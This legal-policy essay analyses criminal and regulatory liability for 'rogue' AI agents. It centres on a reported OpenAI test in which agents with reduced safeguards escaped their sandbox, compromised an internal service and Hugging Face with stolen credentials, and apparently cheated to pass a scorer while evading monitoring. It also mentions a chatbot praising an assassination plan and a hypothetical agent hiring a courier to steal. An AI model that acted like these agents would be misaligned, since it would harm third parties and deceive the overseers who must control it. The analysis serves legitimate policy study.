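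The government did not have to prove at trial that Morris meant to crash anything. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the CFAA's intent requirement, as it then stood, applied to the access and not to the damage. He received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The case helps prosecutors in one respect, because Morris was guilty of accessing the computers his program entered even though he did not choose them individually. Someone who sends an AI agent to break into whatever it can find should therefore be guilty even if the agent picks the victims.

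But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers without permission, although he did not plan the crashes. In July, the break-in at Hugging Face was itself unplanned. The two cases would be much closer if Morris had been testing his program on an isolated network and it had got out on its own.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, a few weeks before the breach, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In Section 4, he directs the Attorney General to prioritise CFAA prosecutions of anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", as quoted by Cohen and colleagues. They conclude that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier.

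That conclusion seems too strong. An analysis by the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation (2026) notes that the order relies on existing statutes and creates no new offences. A president can set prosecutors' priorities, but only Congress can remove the need to prove intent. The order's wording also fits misuse better than rogue conduct, since a person who "utilizes" AI to break into a computer presumably knows what they are using it for.

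### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The first appeals court ruling on AI agents and the CFAA came on August 4, 2026. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's site, and Perplexity would not label the Assistant's visits in a way that let Amazon block them. Amazon sued. In March, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the case is over.

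The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) wrote that the Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click, and that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

Amazon argued that because Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant's autonomous actions, those actions were Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. The court reasoned that "whoever" in the CFAA means a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user. As the digital rights group EFF put it, this made difficult questions about an AI system's intent irrelevant.

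The court also relied on the rule of lenity, which requires judges to resolve real ambiguities in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even when a company brings a civil claim under the CFAA, because the same words define the crime. Smith worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. This is also a good reason to reject a creative reading of the recklessness clause.

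The ruling decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and Smith wrote that the court was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, or under the CFAA if it controlled the Assistant differently. Konnath (2026) reported in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

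The Assistant was also doing what its users wanted, so the case did not involve rogue conduct. The July agents were working for OpenAI, and they contacted Hugging Face's servers without going through anyone's browser. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that a court may treat an agent differently if it contacts another company's servers directly. If the agents were tools, OpenAI was using them, so the ruling may make it easier to prove that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face, though it doesn't help prove that OpenAI intended to.

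The ruling would create a bigger problem if a customer's agent went rogue, because neither the customer nor the developer would be guilty. On the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Andrew may be the person who accessed the gym's booking system when his agent allegedly hacked it, but he didn't intend any hacking. The developer might have foreseen the hacking, but on the same reasoning it didn't access the system.

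It is unclear how much a developer can do before it becomes the one accessing the site. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman describes an "undefined and currently invisible line" and expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

California's computer-crime law is slightly broader, because it also covers a person who "causes" someone else's computer to be accessed. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI under this law, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI is contesting the lawsuit. OpenAI clearly caused the July break-in in some sense, but the offence requires the person to act knowingly, so the nonprofit faces much the same problem as a federal prosecutor.

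### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 would be relevant to a similar breach with a sufficient link to the UK. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. The intent doesn't have to be directed at any particular computer, so a hacker who would have settled for getting into any bank can still commit the offence.

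That rule does not appear to cover OpenAI. Its staff wanted the agents to get into programs, but those programs were test targets, and the staff knew that this access was authorised. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) likewise finds that the intent required by section 1 appears to be missing.

Section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor. It covers a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knows the act is unauthorised, and either intends to impair the computer or is reckless about impairing it. Doing an act includes "causing an act to be done", so it probably doesn't matter that software performed it.

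However, recklessness in section 3 relates to the harm, as in the American clause. HSF Kramer argue that section 3 would not seem to apply to someone who didn't know the act against the other computer would happen. A person can hardly know that an act is unauthorised without knowing about the act. HSF Kramer add that the question is untested.

The British and American statutes therefore have the same gap. They punish someone who breaks in on purpose and is reckless about the consequences, but they do not clearly punish someone who is reckless about whether their software will break in.

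### Attributing intent to software

The law could fill the gap by attributing a state of mind to the AI system itself, based on how it behaves. For civil claims, Rhode Island's H 8052 would have presumed that the system had the state of mind of a person who acted similarly. The problem also arises in fraud, which generally requires someone to know that a statement is false, or not to care whether it is true. Suppose the café owner tells an AI agent to sell an old espresso machine, and the agent invents a service history to get a better price. The owner never saw the statement. The buyer could usually undo the sale without proving dishonesty, but would struggle to recover damages for fraud.

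Ayres and Balkin see this problem wherever liability depends on intention, since people could escape liability by leaving the work to an agent. They suggest that the law either presume that an agent intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and apply a duty of reasonable care or strict liability. Either way, the people and companies that design and use the agent would be responsible for reducing the risk.

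Their example is defamation. An American politician who sues a newspaper over a false story has to prove that it knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Courts adopted this demanding test so that people would not be afraid to discuss public affairs. A chatbot can't be afraid of a lawsuit, so Ayres and Balkin would compare a chatbot that invents a crime with a badly designed product, and would not ask what it knew. (Its developer can be afraid of one, and may make the chatbot refuse to discuss politicians at all.)

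This approach is convincing for compensation but much harder to apply to punishment. An AI system can't go to prison, so a court would have to pass the system's attributed intent on to a human or a company. Under existing law, an adult who sends a small child to steal a purse is guilty of theft because the child is an "innocent agent" and the adult has the guilty mind. Rogue conduct would roughly reverse this, because the AI system would have the intent and the person behind it would be innocent.

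### Operational agency

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using an AI system's behaviour as evidence about the humans who built and ran it. Courts would examine three characteristics of the system, each standing in for something the law normally looks for in a person. The last column lists what a court might consider in the July breach.

| Characteristic | Stands in for | Evidence from July |
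|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Intent | The agents went to Hugging Face for clues about how to pass the test |
| Predictive processing | Foresight | One agent noted that it was attacking a third party, "potentially outside intended scope" |
| Safety architecture | Standard of care | OpenAI reduced the safeguards and did not monitor the agents' written reasoning |

The court would then draw a graph linking these characteristics to the developer, any company that fine-tuned the model, the deployer and the user, and use it to divide responsibility among them. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the AI system to the human choices behind it, without making the system a legal person.

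They illustrate the problem with a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user made a lawful and very general request, and the developer can argue that it built a general-purpose tool. If the graph showed that the developer trained CreatorBot to gather as much data as possible and gave it no way to recognise copyrighted material, that would be good evidence against the developer.

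The method could be valuable in a civil case but is weaker as a substitute for *mens rea*, because the first two characteristics describe the system and the third describes how careful its makers were. A court could find that the July agents pursued a goal and foresaw that they were leaving the test's intended scope, but still know only that OpenAI was careless. To show that a person was reckless, the prosecutor would need evidence that the person was aware of the risk, such as an email discussing it.

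### Offences of reckless release

Another option is to require a guilty state of mind about releasing the system rather than about the intrusion. Mishcon de Reya ask whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real cyber harm. The prosecutor would no longer need to show that anyone meant to enter the victim's computer. The idea has some precedent, since many US states already punish people who recklessly put others in danger of serious injury, even if nobody gets hurt.

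Choosing between "negligently" and "recklessly" could decide a case like OpenAI's. A recklessness offence would apply only if someone at the company had realised that the agents might attack outsiders. Different people saw different warnings, so the leaders handling the July 5 incident, like the boys in *R v G*, might not have been reckless about a danger they failed to see. A negligence offence would not require that awareness, but it would make people criminals for failing to notice something. Either offence would also need to cover internal tests, since OpenAI never released its research model.

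Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers crimes that happen offline because an AI agent hires people. A website called RentAHuman already lets agents do this. In one advertisement, an agent offered to pay someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi in Barcelona. Suppose an agent with a lawful task decides it needs a rival's prototype, and pays a courier to collect a box from the rival's office. The courier thinks the job is legitimate, the user never asked for a theft, and the agent can't have a guilty mind in law, so possibly nobody is guilty of the theft.

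A person can commit a crime by encouraging one, but English law requires an intention to encourage. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot in December 2021 that he planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan wise and told him he could do it. Chail was later arrested with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. A human friend who gave the same replies and meant them could have been guilty of encouraging the crime.

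Krook proposes different rules for different people:

- Users, and the people whom agents hire, would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.
- Anyone who knowingly bypassed an AI system's guardrails would commit an offence that requires intent.
- Developers would be strictly liable for harm to the public and for systemic risks.

The first rule is the least attractive because courts could use it to convict Andrew once most people know that agents sometimes cheat. It would also make the courier easier to punish than the company that trained the agent, if courts decided that the harm was not serious enough to count as harm to the public.

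### The AI Agent Accountability Act

*US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents held on September 30, 2026. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that it is difficult under current law to hold anyone responsible for agents' acts, especially computer crimes that no human intended, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). The next day, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the CFAA to make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by their agents.

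Under the bill, developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, even if nobody intended a break-in. For developers, this would in effect make a kind of negligence a crime. OpenAI knew that its July agents could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. A court would therefore focus on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable, as it would in a negligence case.

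It is less clear what an operator would have to know. According to MeriTalk, the bill covers operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. In 葉's summary, operators must know that the agent will recklessly cause the damage. Almost everyone who runs an agent knows that they are running it, so under the first version, Andrew could face a criminal charge if his agent damaged the gym's booking system. Under the second, he would be safe, and OpenAI probably would be too, as an operator. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* gives a third version, from before the announcement, in which users are liable if they knowingly deploy an agent and allow it to commit crimes. "Allow" suggests that the user has at least some idea of what the agent is doing.

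Both summaries of the bill also describe the agent itself as acting recklessly. A person is reckless when they realise there is a risk and ignore it. A court would have to decide what recklessness means for software, perhaps by looking at the agent's written reasoning or by asking how a person would have behaved. The description also fits awkwardly with Hawley's statement at the hearing that agents are just products, because nobody would call a product reckless, even a dangerous one.

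The bill would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences. Murphy said it would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison, and Hawley had called for higher criminal penalties. The reports of the announcement don't give maximum sentences, but the current five-year maximum for recklessly causing damage is a rough guide to the maximum a first offence might carry.

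The civil part would need careful drafting because the CFAA now bans claims for negligent software design, and a claim that a developer failed to build in reasonable safeguards looks very much like one. Unless the bill removes or limits that ban, a developer could use the ban as a defence.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that the senators had introduced the bill. It was still only a proposal on November 9, when Dickinson Wright wrote about it, and it doesn't seem to have advanced since. President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. If the bill passed, it would limit how far developers can protect themselves by contract, because a contract can decide which company pays for a loss but can't transfer a developer's prison sentence to a customer. Dickinson Wright report that a major AI provider's new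 contract makes business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

### Objections to criminal liability without personal intent

A conviction publicly marks someone as deserving blame and can send them to prison. Many lawyers think it is unjust to convict someone who neither wanted the harm nor realised it might happen. An engineer who overlooks a flaw in a sandbox may cause expensive damage but does not intend it, unlike someone who breaks into a company to steal from it.

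The law already makes some exceptions. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in one of its food warehouses. He hadn't caused the infestation and had told subordinates to deal with it, but he had the authority to fix it and had received a warning about an earlier one. He was fined $250. In Britain, a company, but not its managers, can be guilty of corporate manslaughter if a gross failure in how managers run the business causes a death, even if no manager intended any harm.

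These precedents support fining AI companies more than they support imprisoning executives. A $250 fine is far less severe than the prison terms Murphy has in mind. But a company can treat fines and civil damages as a business cost, and its shareholders bear them, while the people who made the decision may have left. The case for criminal liability is therefore strongest when someone senior understood the danger and went ahead anyway. A recklessness offence would cover that person without convicting everyone who made a mistake.

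Criminal liability could also fall on the wrong people. Krook describes a "many hands" problem, in which a bad result comes from many small decisions and no one person is clearly to blame. The easiest person to prosecute might be the on-call employee who decided in June that a suspicious run could continue, because that decision can be traced to one person at a specific time. The executives who set the testing schedule and decided how much monitoring to pay for would be harder to connect to the harm.

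Vague offences also make it hard for people to know what is illegal. The July test was meant to find out how dangerous a model was, and developers can't learn that without letting the model try. If "reasonable safeguards" has no clear meaning, a cautious company might stop running such tests, and the public would know less about what its models can do. A legislature could reduce this problem by listing the required precautions, such as continuous monitoring and someone with the power to stop the run, but it would need to update the list often.

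Like civil liability, a recklessness offence could discourage companies from investigating and recording risks. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document every decision to reduce safeguards, because a careful risk analysis can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. But the same document proves that the company knew about the risk, so prosecutors would find it hardest to convict a company that had never looked into the danger. The Hawley-Murphy bill addresses this by including developers that merely had "reason to know", but this threatens people with prison for what they failed to find out.

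## Whether statutes treat rogue conduct as a separate category

Criminal law is hard to apply to acts that an AI system takes without being asked, because it usually requires a human who intended them. Some recent AI safety laws avoid this problem by describing what the system did, such as escaping its developer's control, regardless of what anyone at the company wanted. These laws come close to making rogue conduct a legal category, but they use it mainly to decide when a company must assess a risk or report an incident. They don't let an injured person claim damages because a system went rogue, and most apply only when the danger is enormous.

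### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which contains two relevant definitions.

The first is "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

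- Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

Helping with a weapon is usually misuse, but the other two items cover a good deal of rogue conduct. Much as in the Rhode Island bills, the comparison with a human means that nobody has to decide whether software can have a guilty mind. The comparison isn't needed for cyberattacks.

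A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that they get around the company's oversight. The company also regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments it makes of those internal risks.

The second definition, "critical safety incident", determines what a developer must report. It has four categories:

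- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

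The developer must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques", and its thresholds produce some strange results. The examples below are invented.

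| What an escaped AI agent does | Must the developer report it to California? |
|---|---|
| Breaks into a company's servers and causes $5 million of damage | Only if the deception category applies |
| Does the same to many companies and causes $900 million of damage | Apparently only if the deception category applies |
| Does the same and causes $1.1 billion of damage | Yes |
| Disrupts a clinic's computers, and one patient breaks a wrist as a result | Yes, as a loss of control that caused an injury |

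One broken wrist is therefore enough for a report, even though $900 million of damage may not be. This is partly a compromise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators responded to the bill's opponents by limiting some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

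### Did OpenAI have to report the breach?

Nobody died or was injured in the July breach, and Hugging Face's known losses were far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could have required a report to California. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written soon after OpenAI's first disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought it at least uncertain whether each element of that category was met. Evidence that came out in August strengthens the case for a report, but probably not enough to make one mandatory.

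The model must use deception against its own developer. OpenAI's agents got out of the sandbox by exploiting a software flaw, which is no more deception than picking a lock is. They used stolen credentials against Hugging Face, which looks more like deception, but Hugging Face wasn't their developer. In July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything from the company. The later investigation showed that they expected a scorer to check how they had got their answers. If they were trying to pass off cheating as honest work, they were trying to deceive OpenAI. A lawyer for OpenAI could reply that the agents didn't subvert any monitoring, because the scorer never checked how they got their answers.

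SB 53's exception for tests is less of an obstacle, because it applies only to the deception category and covers only tests designed to elicit the behaviour in question. ExploitGym measures hacking, and OpenAI did not design it to find out whether agents would deceive OpenAI. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstated the exception when it reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

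Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest element was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the breach caused limited losses and came nowhere near mass injury. The best reply is that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both. A breach with limited losses is also decent evidence that a much more harmful one is possible. But the statute requires a *material* increase in the risk of something that kills dozens of people or costs $1 billion, and OpenAI could plausibly have denied that there was one.

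The prevailing view is that OpenAI had no duty to report the breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the breach fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it anyway, on July 21. A mandatory report would probably have added little, because it only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. The report would also have been confidential and not due until early August.

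### The wording New York dropped

New York's legislature came much closer to making rogue conduct a separate category when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Under that version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a reportable "safety incident" could be a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Almost the same words had appeared in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

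On its own, that phrase would cover nearly everything an AI agent does, since no user requests each step. The Act narrowed it by requiring the incident to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", though the harm itself did not have to happen. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting unsupervised in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it. The Act also covered critical failures of a developer's technical or administrative controls if they provided the same evidence of increased risk.

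Under the working definition, conduct is rogue if nobody requested the act and the act crossed a limit. New York's phrase covered the first condition, and California's "evading the control" covers the second. A legislature that wanted to define rogue conduct could reasonably combine them.

The 2025 wording would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI could again have disputed the increase in risk. More importantly, it might also have covered an earlier incident. On July 5, OpenAI's responders found that agents had deeply compromised an internal service. If that was a critical failure of controls that showed an increased risk, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours, by July 8. Agents reached the internet that day and began to compromise Hugging Face three days later.

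New York officials might not have done anything useful with a short notice in three days. But someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing what had gone wrong and why it was dangerous. That person might have asked around and heard about the message board that another team had seen in May.

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* removes all of this wording by repealing the whole article that the 2025 Act created and replacing it. The new article has no "safety incident" and no phrase about a user's request. Instead, it uses California's "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley.

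New York seems to have made the change to match California. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53, and that the bill's sponsors then bargained to put some stricter terms back. Technology lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform so that companies know what to expect, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the result as a step away from "patchwork policy" in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025). These accounts don't mention any objection to the words about a user's request, which seem to have disappeared only because the rest of the 2025 text did.

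The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline. In New York, it runs from when a developer discovers an incident or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred, whereas California's deadline runs only from discovery. The New York rule is better suited to rogue conduct, because a company may take a long time to confirm that its own agents were responsible. But the sponsors lost a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million.

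Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315. Arnold and Llerena report that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so a breach outside one state's definition is outside all three.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

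- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", including the main frontier developers, must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A single death is enough, and there is no billion-dollar threshold. The EU's definition applies whether or not anyone requested the act, so it covers misuse and malfunction as well as rogue conduct.

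The EU comes nearer to a separate category in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the AI Act and that OpenAI has signed. The Code lists "loss of control" among the risks that every signatory must assess, and describes it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". California has no definition of the term. The Code's definition requires no injury or financial loss, and it concerns humans' ability to control the model rather than the model's goals.

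On that description, OpenAI lost control of its agents in July. It could presumably have shut them down once it knew what they were doing, but for about nine days it didn't know. Under the Code, signatories have to assess the risk of losing control and take safety measures, but they have to file a report only if there is also a serious incident. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved.

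It is debatable whether the breach was a serious incident under the AI Act. Compromised servers and stolen code might count as serious harm to property, and any personal data in the stolen files could raise a question of fundamental rights. OpenAI's strongest argument would be that the Act generally doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument fits the unreleased research model well, but would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. In any case, the Commission couldn't have fined OpenAI in July, because its enforcement powers over these models began on August 2.

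Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. American officials might therefore one day learn about an American company's incident from their European counterparts.

### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed description of lost control is in an exemption from competition law proposed by Bob Latta, a Republican US representative from Ohio. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let companies exchange information about AI security risks without breaking antitrust law. One risk it lists is an AI system's potential to "substantially reduce" the ability of its developer, user or a government to oversee, contain, disable or terminate it, including through deceptive or evasive activity.

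Latta's definition has several advantages over California's. It expressly covers training and testing, requires no death or financial loss, and doesn't depend on proving deception, which is only one example of how a system might get out of control. Agents that left a sandbox and attacked another company would easily meet the definition. The amendment, dated June 18, 2026, would have allowed OpenAI to discuss the risk with Anthropic or Google, and even to agree with them to delay a model, as long as they first notified the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission. But it would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone about the risk.

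In September, after the breach, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Competitors who agree to slow down together risk an antitrust lawsuit, but Latta's exemption could protect them if they acted in good faith and only for safety.

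The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go furthest, but it has not become law. It would prohibit superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Because the prohibition depends on a system's traits, a developer could violate it with a model that had never done anything wrong. It would not cover an agent of modest ability that deletes a company's database unless that agent had one of the listed traits.

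The table compares the definitions.

| Definition | Harm or risk required | What it triggers | The July breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Catastrophic risk" (California; New York from 2027) | Foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage | A published plan for managing the risk | The conduct fits, but the scale is disputable |
| "Critical safety incident" (California; New York from 2027) | Death, injury or catastrophe, or else deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | A report within 15 days, or 72 hours in New York | Report doubtful |
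| "Safety incident" (New York's 2025 text, since repealed) | Evidence of an increased risk of critical harm | A report within 72 hours | Report probably required |
| "Serious incident" (EU AI Act) | Death, or serious harm of several other kinds | A report to the AI Office | Report debatable |
| "Loss of control" (EU Code of Practice) | None | Risk assessment and safety measures | Covered, but no report for this reason alone |
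| Loss of oversight or control (Latta amendment) | None | Permission for companies to share information | Covered, but no report |
| "Precursor" traits (superintelligence bill) | None | Prohibition | Depends on the model's traits |

### What an injured company gains from these laws

Hugging Face cannot sue under the laws on reporting and risk assessment. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The New York State Senate's amended text bars private lawsuits, as the 2025 version did. Both states preserve existing rights, so a victim can still sue for negligence.

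A violation of the statute might help with that negligence claim, because US courts often treat breaking a safety law as evidence of carelessness. Failing to report the July breach would be poor evidence, since a missing report can't have caused a break-in that had already happened. Proof that a developer had broken its own published safety plan would be more useful. If the developer had promised in the plan to monitor internal tests continuously and nobody was monitoring them, the claimant could point to a precise standard, a legal duty to meet it, and a failure that may well have led to the harm.

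Rhode Island's H 8052 has probably come closer than any other bill to creating a damages claim for rogue conduct. It would have made developers pay for wrongful acts that no user or intermediary intended or negligently caused. The AI Agent Accountability Act would also create civil liability, but only for hacking.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California relied on much older law when it sued OpenAI over the breach. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on November 16, 2026. Its caption cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. Public Citizen and other nonprofits had used the unfair competition law against five AI companies four days earlier.

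The complaint disputes that the agents went rogue. It dismisses "science fiction fantasies" of rogue systems and alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public it strictly controlled such tests while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

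An Attorney General has an advantage over Hugging Face and the nonprofits because the state can sue without having suffered a loss. But the money could be small. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta wants $2,500 per violation, along with an order requiring monitoring and secure test environments. The penalty would be $1.75 million if a court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as one violation, or $44 million if it counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions. The court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalty in either case.

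The Federal Trade Commission is using a similarly general power. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can break that law by misleading customers about its safeguards, even if none of its AI agents misbehaves.

Bonta's lawsuit has not produced a ruling yet. If it succeeds, opponents of new categories will have a good example of an old law covering a new kind of incident. They would still have to explain how the state would otherwise have learned of the breach, since California knew about it because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to admit responsibility.

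### The case for a separate category

The main argument for a separate category is that it can help identify danger before anyone gets hurt. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because a near miss reveals much the same problem as a collision. An AI agent that leaves its sandbox and does nothing harmful is also a near miss, but SB 53 usually allows the developer to keep it secret.

Arnold and Llerena add that the present rules are circular. A developer has to report deception only if it shows an increased catastrophic risk, but officials may need the report to work out whether the risk has increased. They would base reporting on what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the danger, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking ability or a security failure. They think losing control of a model should be enough to require a report even if no harm follows,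 though other events should qualify too.

OpenAI now supports part of this, though it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation. Such a rule would have prohibited OpenAI from leaving its monitoring tools switched off, as it did in July.

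A category based on conduct also removes the need to prove a guilty mind. An official deciding whether OpenAI should have filed a report only has to establish what the agents did and what limits they crossed. This is much easier than proving what someone intended, and a lower standard is fair when the consequence is having to file a report rather than going to prison.

If developers had to report every incident separately, the state would receive so many reports that most would go unread. A developer that runs 10,000 agent tasks a day, with the agent crossing some limit in one of every 500, usually by opening a file it shouldn't have, would send 20 reports a day, or 7,300 a year. A legislature could require prompt reports only when an agent leaves its test environment or enters someone else's system, and accept a periodic summary of the rest. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest periodic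 reporting, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports.

Cost is a related objection. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" around established companies, because new competitors would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary. The cost of monitoring is a better reason to exempt small companies than the cost of reporting, since a developer that already knows its agent has hacked someone can write a short report cheaply. SB 53 already requires all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue face a penalty for failing to do so.

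### Does the category help companies blame the machine?

Like the word "rogue", a separate legal category for rogue conduct could shift attention from the company to its software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Khlaaf thinks these terms lead people to confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, the part of training that scores a model's behaviour. On this view, the agents were using access OpenAI had given them to do a task it had assigned, and they did it in a bad way because OpenAI had trained them badly.

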